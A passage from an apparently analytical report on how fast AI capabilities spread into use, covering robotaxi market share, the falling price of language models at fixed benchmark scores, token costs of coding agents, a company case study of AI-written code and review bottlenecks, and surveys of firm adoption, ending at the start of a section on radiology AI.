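The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo received about a quarter of ride-hailing spending within its San Francisco service area in spring 2025. Waymo's fares were higher than its rivals', so its share of trips was somewhat lower. Its rides nationwide had grown about fivefold over the previous year. If its San Francisco rides grew at the same rate, Waymo passed 10% of the local market in late 2024, four years after the capability date. Most of the newer cities must be far below 10%, because their fleets have 50 to 200 cars or fewer.

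Driverless cars provide a tiny share of ride-hailing trips nationally. Waymo's half a million rides a week amount to about 26 million a year. Lyft reported more than 800 million rides in 2024, nearly all of them in the United States, and Uber is roughly three times as large there. Waymo's share of US ride-hailing trips is therefore about 0.8%. Tesla, Zoox and the other operators appear too small to lift the driverless share far above 1%.

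Operators would need about 50,000 cars to provide 10% of American trips at today's 125 rides per car each week. If Waymo meets its target for 2027 and keeps doubling its fleet every six months, it would have that many in the second half of 2028. It would also need enough passengers for those cars. In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides.

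## Language models at a fixed level of capability

Between March 2023 and December 2024, the price of matching OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test of doctoral-level science fell from $37.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. No robot or robot part in the earlier cases fell in price nearly as fast. But estimates of how fast language-model prices fall in general range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, and the lowest are slower than the decline in lidar prices, which halved each year.

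### Building the price series

To track the price of a fixed capability, researchers choose a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. For each date, they find the cheapest available model that scores at least that high. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time and calculate the yearly rate of decline from its slope.

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Each output token costs several times as much as an input token. Researchers usually combine the two into one price, often assuming three input tokens for every output token.

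Epoch AI collected such prices for six benchmarks. The table below shows the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each row is a model that reached that score at a new low price.

| Release | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
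| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

Between the first and last data points, the price fell by a factor of 312 in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's fitted line falls from $53 to $0.08 over the same period, a steeper decline of 40-fold a year.

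The price fell unevenly, which the line does not show. It dropped 12-fold in one week when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, then hardly changed between May and December 2024. The chosen score is also very low. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-4 got only 33%. The series therefore tracks the price of weak performance on a hard exam rather than expert knowledge.

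### Why the estimates differ

Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching a given model's score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The declines were slowest for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak model. The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on only four models released within seven months. The last of them, Phi 4, cost $0.12, compared with $2.19 for the one before. Before Phi 4, the price had been falling about 29-fold a year, so that single release produced most of the 900-fold rate.

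Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for models with the same score.

The study measures price as the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that uses more tokens counts as more expensive. It covers many more models than Epoch AI's analysis and a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of running GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and the cost of running Mock AIME, a mathematics test, fell 11.7-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software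 problems, was 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 prices and its confidence interval includes a rise in cost. Including models that were never the best value reduced the estimated decline on GPQA Diamond to 3.8-fold.

The most recent estimate of this kind, from Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, is that the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter, since 2023. It covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is 18 times the rate for lithium batteries and six times the rate for computing. Their example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 and about a 725th of that with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a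 year, so the example is far from typical of their data. They also describe the trend as five years long, but *The price of AI is crashing*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that the measurements begin in 2023 and the earlier part is an extrapolation.

The rate of price decline also depends on how new the capability is. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that prices in Epoch AI's five benchmarks fell 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). If the two years run from the date when a model first reached the score, this slowdown would explain much of the spread in Epoch AI's rates, because the highest are for scores that models had only just reached. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that prices fell 31-fold a year in their highest band of GPQA Diamond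 scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The early rate matters more for predicting break-even, because the wait begins on the capability date.

Two other researchers found much slower declines because they measured something different. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by 47% and 36% a year. Flagship prices had no clear trend, since an exponential curve explained only 3% of their variation.

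Du's tiers depend partly on price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens and economy models below $0.50. A flagship that becomes cheap enough drops out of its tier, which hides part of the price decline. Du also applies the limits inconsistently, since the example of a mid-tier series begins with GPT-4 at $30, well above the flagship threshold. Because the tiers don't hold capability constant, a flagship in 2026 can cost as much as one in 2023 and do far more. The half-lives describe how providers price their product ranges, so they should not be used to measure how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls.

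*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of language models at constant capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu built a hedonic index, which statisticians use for computers and other products that keep improving. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. In logarithms, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year, while average capability rose by an amount worth 0.58 a year at market prices. The difference, 0.51, is equivalent to the 40% fall.

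Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas the other fixed-capability estimates track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The index gives rarely used and popular models equal weight. In Zhu's sample of 56 models, the quality-adjusted price fell about 21-fold a year when weighted by use in 2025, compared with 7-fold unweighted. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the difference suggests that buyers move quickly to the models that offer the best value.

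| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Score, price per token | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Score, cost per question | From 2023 | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score, cost of a benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
| Du | Market tier, price per token | 2020–2026 | 1.6- to 1.9-fold (36–47%) |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, price per token | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |

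The most reasonable estimate is that the price of a newly reached benchmark score falls 5- to 13-fold a year. Two independent teams arrived at this range using different data, and both counted the tokens that models actually used.

### When scores overstate ability

A model's benchmark score can rise more than its general ability if its training data contains the benchmark's questions or its developers tune it to that style of question. This overfitting makes the price of a given capability seem to fall faster than it does, because a small, cheap model can reach a large model's score without being as useful. The threshold method is especially vulnerable because it always picks the cheapest model above a set score, so it tends to select models whose scores most overstate their ability.

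Zhu tested for leaked questions by checking whether newer models did better on particular benchmarks than their overall ability would predict. Ten benchmarks anchor the capability scale, and Zhu could test nine of them. On six of the nine, results differed between newer and older models of the same overall ability, as would happen if questions had leaked. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the yearly decline, measured in logarithms, from 0.51 to 0.34 under Zhu's main method and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another.

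The test can't prove that questions leaked, since newer models may have improved more in some subjects than in others. If questions did leak, overfitting could account for between a third and more than half of the measured decline in Zhu's index. Nobody has made the same correction to the threshold estimates. Even if the correction halved a tenfold annual decline on a log scale, the price would still fall about threefold a year, faster than the price of lidar.

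### From tokens to completed tasks

An employer pays for finished work, and the price of a token is only part of that:

cost per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps as output, even when the user sees only the answer or a short summary. Suppose an older model answers in 500 tokens at $10 per million, and a reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens at $2 per million. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost of an answer has risen from half a cent to two cents.

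The three-to-one blend of input and output is also a poor guide to the cost of agents, AI systems that work through a long task in many steps. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), agents fixing bugs in real software at the lowest reasoning effort read about 27 tokens for every one they wrote. Most of the input was earlier text that they reread at a discounted rate, so output made up 3.6% of tokens but 54% of the cost. Cutting that rate could save users of such agents a lot of money without changing the blended price.

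The cost of the same job varies widely between models. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a run of a data-analysis task cost $8.46 on average with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM, a 154-fold difference. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied costs by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

It is unclear whether the price of a completed task has been falling across the whole market. The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reported in its abstract that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped. Zhu's November revision withdrew that conclusion. None of its twelve estimates for completed tasks could rule out either a rise or a fall. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens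 in earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate, so they cannot refute it.

The evidence is much clearer for a fixed set of exam questions. Roodman's and Gundlach and colleagues' figures include reasoning tokens and still show steep declines in cost. Newer models also do not always need more tokens for the same result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models begin to succeed at lower token budgets than older ones.

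### The rising cost of the best model

New capabilities have become more expensive to run even as the cost of existing ones has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast with the cost per run held constant as they did overall.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts of AI progress neglect the cost of each attempt at a task. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If models keep managing longer tasks only because developers spend more on each attempt, a model might become able to do a job long before anyone can afford to use it for that job.

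Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees and attributes the higher cost to longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In Redwood's comparison, the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of that length, and the share has not risen as models have improved.

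This comparison is more relevant to break-even than the raw rise in cost. However, a 50% success rate is well below a competent person's. If an employer could recognise failures at no cost and try again, and each attempt had the same chance of success, the cost per success would be about 6% of a person's. In practice, someone has to check the work, and that can cost more than the tokens.

If the 3% figure also holds roughly for tasks that models do reliably, many cognitive tasks break even on token costs alone as soon as a model can do them, so a tenfold yearly price decline can't make them break even sooner. The decline would still help with tasks that need many attempts or very large amounts of reasoning.

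### Chips, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into the effects of profit margins, chips and algorithms. They first compared all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fell faster across all models than among open-weight ones, the difference suggests shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight decline by the improvement in chips, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year, and attributed the remainder to algorithms.

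| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better value from chips | 1.4-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year |
| Algorithms, including smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Newer hardware data barely change the result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Using that rate would lower the algorithm estimate for GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to about 3.1.

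The algorithm term is a residual, so it includes any errors in the other two terms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the estimate for relying on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. The term's 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8. The competition term is even less certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both tests.

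This method can't separate the effect of smaller models from that of other algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's prices can be used for a rough estimate. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. In September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and cost $0.08 per million tokens. The price was 750 times lower and the model was 58 times smaller. If running costs are proportional to size, smaller models account for a 58-fold reduction and everything else for about 13-fold. Developers can also activate only part of a large model at a time. According to Du, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

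Du puts more weight on competition, at least for the period since May 2024, when token prices began falling faster. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a model for $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o for $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Early in 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its reasoning model R1, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. The argument is suggestive, but Du assumes that DeepSeek made a profit at that price and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing.

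Competition can remove a profit margin only once, but better chips and algorithms can keep lowering costs. A forecaster who extends the 11.7-fold decline on Mock AIME therefore assumes that margins will keep shrinking 2.5-fold a year. Without the shrinking margins, the decline is 4.7-fold.

### Prices in late 2026

Zhu's index rose by 0.05 between January and July 2026, well within the margin of error. Half of its decline since January 2025 came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

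OpenAI has since cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. GPT-5.6 Sol had a list price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in mid-2026, according to *EEGAgentBench* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, costs $2 and $10, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). At three input tokens per output token, the blended price fell 64% from one Sol model to the next in a few months, without adjusting for any gain in ability.

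The most expensive models in *Same Context, Different Agents* cost up to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in October 2026. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, so even the most expensive models have become cheaper per token.

List prices leave out discounts and changes in what people buy. Roytburg reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, on what American businesses paid. The average price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Part of that drop came from customers switching to simpler models. The share of use going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. The 41% decline is measured from a peak, so it probably overstates the longer trend.

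### A learning rate for tokens

Converting these yearly declines to a learning rate requires a cumulative count of tokens. Google and OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, publish their own token volumes, but no one publishes an industry total.

Chip capacity and spending indirectly indicate how fast token output is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The number of tokens may have grown faster, because more efficient models produce more tokens on the same chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, and that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, buyers were using roughly seven to nine times as many tokens each year as the year before. If growth is steady, cumulative output grows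 at the same rate as yearly output.

The table shows the learning rate for several price declines and three rates of growth in cumulative tokens.

| Yearly price decline | Tokens grow 4.6-fold | Tokens grow 10-fold | Tokens grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold (Zhu) | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| 2.2-fold (average token, Fortune) | 30% | 21% | 11% |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 52% | 38% | 22% |
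| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 69% | 54% | 32% |

With roughly tenfold growth in tokens, the average token has a learning rate of about 21%, almost exactly the conventional figure for aircraft. At a fixed benchmark score, the rate is between 38% and 54%. The bottom of that range is just above the 37% for lidar and within the 33–42% for robot arms. The fixed-score rate better reflects the price of a fixed level of capability, but it is calculated from the fall in price at one score and the growth in all tokens, including those from much better models.

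Even a 50% rate may not mean that producing tokens lowers their cost. If customers spend the same total every year and the price falls tenfold for any reason, they buy ten times as many tokens, and the formula gives 50%. Better algorithms have a similar effect, because a model that needs a third as much computing is cheaper to run and the same chips can produce three times as many tokens. Cheaper tokens then cause the growth in volume. Companies learn from running models at scale, but much of the algorithmic progress comes from research that might have happened with far fewer users.

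With that caution, the learning rates help to explain the gap with robots. If the price of tokens falls tenfold a year while their volume grows tenfold, the price falls about 43 times as fast, in logarithms, as the price of robot arms did. Cumulative token volume doubles about 25 times as often as that of arms, if arms doubled four times in thirty years, and the steeper fall per doubling adds a further factor of only 1.7. The same token price falls 3.3 times as fast as the price of Hesai's lidars did between 2022 and 2025, with a factor of 2.2 from faster growth and 1.5 from the higher learning rate.

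Much of language models' advantage over robots may therefore come from how fast their volume can grow. If lidar's volume had grown tenfold a year at the same 37% learning rate, its price would have fallen 4.6-fold a year, close to the lower estimate for language models. Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales also grew quickly, by more than 13-fold in 2025, but its average price fell by only 36%. That growth started from 417 robots, and a factory can't repeat it for long, whereas a provider of language models can raise output with a software update or by renting more chips.

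The supply of chips and power will eventually limit token growth too. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If cumulative tokens grew only that fast, a 50% learning rate would lower prices by 60% a year, which is not much faster than the steepest decline in lidar prices.

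## AI in software development and other office work

Programming should have one of the shortest deployment lags of any work AI can do, because the product is text, computers can test much of it automatically, and developers can download new tools. If falling token prices quickly lead to more finished work in any field, they should in programming. Some companies have handed most of their code writing to AI within a few years. But the amount of finished software has grown much less, and other offices use AI mainly to help with a few tasks.

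### From code completion to whole tasks

In June 2022, GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, launched Copilot, a tool that suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and in September 2023 Copilot and its rival Cursor added chat to the programs where developers write code. From early 2025, interactive agents could edit several files, run tests and correct their own mistakes while the developer watched. On 19 May 2025, GitHub introduced an autonomous agent that works alone on a task on a remote computer and returns changes for review. This chronology comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

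June 2022 can serve as the capability date for completing lines of code. The date for whole programming tasks is harder to choose. A product went on sale in May 2025, but that doesn't show it was as reliable as a competent developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025. It also notes that reviewers regarded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as a large advance. The capability date for many ordinary programming tasks therefore probably lies between May and November 2025.

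### How much code AI writes

Google said that AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell coding tools and reported these figures themselves.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python. They applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) by 170,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of functions in the United States. This independent estimate makes Google's earlier figure of 25% believable. The later figures have no such check, although they resemble those of the company that He and colleagues studied, which labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored by April 2026.

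If the deployment date is when AI writes 10% of new code, Google reached it by October 2024, 28 months after Copilot's launch. However, the share of code AI writes doesn't measure the share of labour it replaces, because a developer may spend as long describing and checking a difficult change as it would have taken to write it.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The company did not limit how many people could use AI or how many tokens they consumed, so price could not restrict its developers' use.

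He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Some of that increase would have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The study's main estimate is that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026.

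The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small an increase to distinguish from no effect. Many large employers depend on old code, so they may gain less than this company did.

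### Where the gain was lost

The company soon ran short of reviewers. Its pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving a written comment on 21% of requests, down from 39%.

AI-authored requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other requests of the same size by the same developer, but they did not need more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds. The paper also reports that Google developers used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments, so software can take over some of this work too.

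Reduced review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain because nobody understands it.

Demirer and colleagues traced the loss across the whole process for more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

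| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions users can install, rose by only 30%. Lines of code increased 17-fold, but this is the least informative figure because a longer program is not necessarily better. Code completion alone raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised them by 20%. Together, these increases account for the full 30%, so autonomous agents seem to have added many commits but hardly any releases.

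The explanation that Demirer and colleagues test is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Someone has to review changes, coordinate them with other people's and decide what to build. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human work stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that the earlier output is a poor substitute for human work. If θ is one half, a 2.8-fold increase in the earlier output raises the next stage's output by 24%, and an infinite increase would raise it by only 26%. Even if code became free, output at such a stage would therefore rise little further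 unless people could review the code faster or stop reviewing it.

The formula exaggerates how firm the limit is because it assumes that developers don't shift their time from writing to review, which they can do in practice. It also can't show how much of the loss comes from testing, because testing is not a separate stage in the data. Agents can run tests, but people still have to judge whether the tests cover what users need.

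Demand may limit the gains even after software is released. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but not noticeably on SourceForge, another software marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps are poor or users need more time to find them.

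Some of the missing gain may be in software that companies write for their own use, which app stores don't cover. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people at companies and other organisations, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) does not report how well the replacements worked.

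### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in the wider economy range from under a fifth to more than three quarters, mostly because surveys count different things.

| What the survey counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Late 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
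| US labour force at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Firms using AI in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | About 70% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18%, 41% and 78% figures. The 18% is a Census Bureau figure that gives every firm the same weight, regardless of size. The 78% includes everyone who works at a firm that has adopted AI, even those who never use it. The employment-weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The four-country figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives.

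The Census Bureau has the longest series on AI use by firms, but the Bureau changed its question partway through. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). This includes uses such as marketing and drafting emails, so the jump to about 18% that month overstates growth. On the new question, the share then rose to 22% by July 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of sampled businesses answered the survey's detailed AI questions, so the true share could differ if AI users were more or less willing to answer.

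Firms have predicted this growth well. In an official US analysis reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Because the growth is steady and firms plan it half a year ahead, it does not look like a sudden response to price cuts.

Large firms and those that mainly handle information adopted AI fastest. In spring 2026, the share of firms using AI was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, under 20% among those with four or fewer, and 50–60% among the largest information, finance and professional services firms. McKinsey found that 40% of organisations with revenue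 of at least $1 billion were using AI agents at scale in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

### Using AI and automating work

A firm can use AI without automating any of its work. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopting firms use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it solely to help workers with their tasks. Writing and editing is by far the most common task. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% of firms that have replaced tasks with AI replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

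Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over 80% of their firms reported that AI had affected neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

An earlier Danish study found something similar. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the records showed no effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. Those results predate capable agents, so they are little evidence of what agents can do. The newer international survey is broader but uses executives' impressions instead of pay records.

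McKinsey's survey shows the same gap between workers and firms. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. 14% said AI had reduced their workforce over the past year, although 32% of respondents to the previous survey had expected it to. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

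Workers can save time without their firm producing more. An analyst who writes a report an hour faster may spend the hour improving it, answer more email or go home earlier. The firm gains only if it gives her more useful work or reorganises the jobs around hers. Few firms have done so. About three quarters of McKinsey's "high performers", the 6% of respondents who reported large benefits from AI, said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of the others. Most North Carolina firms that use AI had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

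### Four different lags

The lag for digital work can range from almost nothing to more than four years, depending on whether deployment means access, use, automation or increased output. Workers have access when they can open the tool, and use begins when they open it for work. A task is automated when the system completes it and a person at most checks the result. Output increases when the organisation or its customers end up with more finished work.

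The times in the table run from the launch of Copilot (June 2022) for code completion, GitHub's autonomous agent (May 2025) for whole programming tasks, and ChatGPT (November 2022) for other office work. Systems usually launch before they are reliable, so these times are upper estimates.

| Stage | Software development | Other office work |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Almost none | Almost none, unless an employer forbids the tool |
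| Use | About 3 years to reach 90% of developers | At most 21 months to reach a third of workers |
| Tasks automated | At most 28 months until AI wrote a quarter of Google's code; 11 months until it wrote 90% of requests at one company | About 4 years so far, with no sign that AI has replaced 10% of tasks |
| Output gained | Up to 4 years for 30% more releases among adopters; no increase in use of new apps | About 4 years so far, with no effect at most firms |

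The 90% figure for developers is a 2025 Google estimate cited by He and colleagues. The office figure comes from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, which reports that 33% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024 and 45% in May 2026.

Software developers automated the writing of code quickly because they could check it and undo mistakes. Few other office tasks have an equivalent of a test suite, and a wrong figure in a contract or a tax return can do harm long before anyone finds it. Slightly better models therefore may not be enough for other offices to automate as quickly.

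### Whether price held firms back

A rough estimate from the business-software company's spending suggests that tokens could have cost nine times as much and still been cheaper than hiring developers to do the extra work. In April 2026 the company used $856 of tokens per developer in Claude Code, its main AI tool. If AI raised output 1.46-fold, about 14 of each developer's 44.3 requests that month were extra, at a token cost of $61 each. A developer who costs $150,000 a year and submits 21.2 requests a month without AI costs about $590 per request. The estimate leaves out other AI tools and the extra review. An hour of a colleague's time costs $75 at that salary, more than the tokens for one extra request.

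On these figures, token costs were already far below break-even in the first months when agents could do whole tasks, yet the company took ten months to reach its target. Although token prices fell, its spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and more than tenfold per request, because developers gave the tool much more work.

Most firms that don't plan to use AI give reasons unrelated to price. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use it in the next six months, about 63% said it was not applicable to their operations, according to the NC Department of Commerce, and lack of knowledge was the second most common reason. Poets & Quants (2026), an education news site, reports a national figure of 61.6% for "not applicable". Some of these firms may be wrong about what AI could do for them, but a lower token price wouldn't correct that.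 Small firms also pay much the same list prices as large ones, so their slower adoption probably reflects the fixed effort of choosing a system, setting it up and training staff.

Price limits AI use by some of the heaviest users. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their organisation's use of AI, with the highest share in technology (25%). Among high performers, 18% had limited their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of other respondents. Cheaper tokens would let these firms run more agents, but people would still have to review much of the additional code.

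## AI that reads medical scans

The United States has more radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, than it had ten years ago, and many hospitals can't find enough of them. Yet reading scans looks like an ideal job for digital AI, because the scan is already a computer file, the result is a few lines of text, and a hospital can add software without buying a new scanner. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

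### The forecast and the job market

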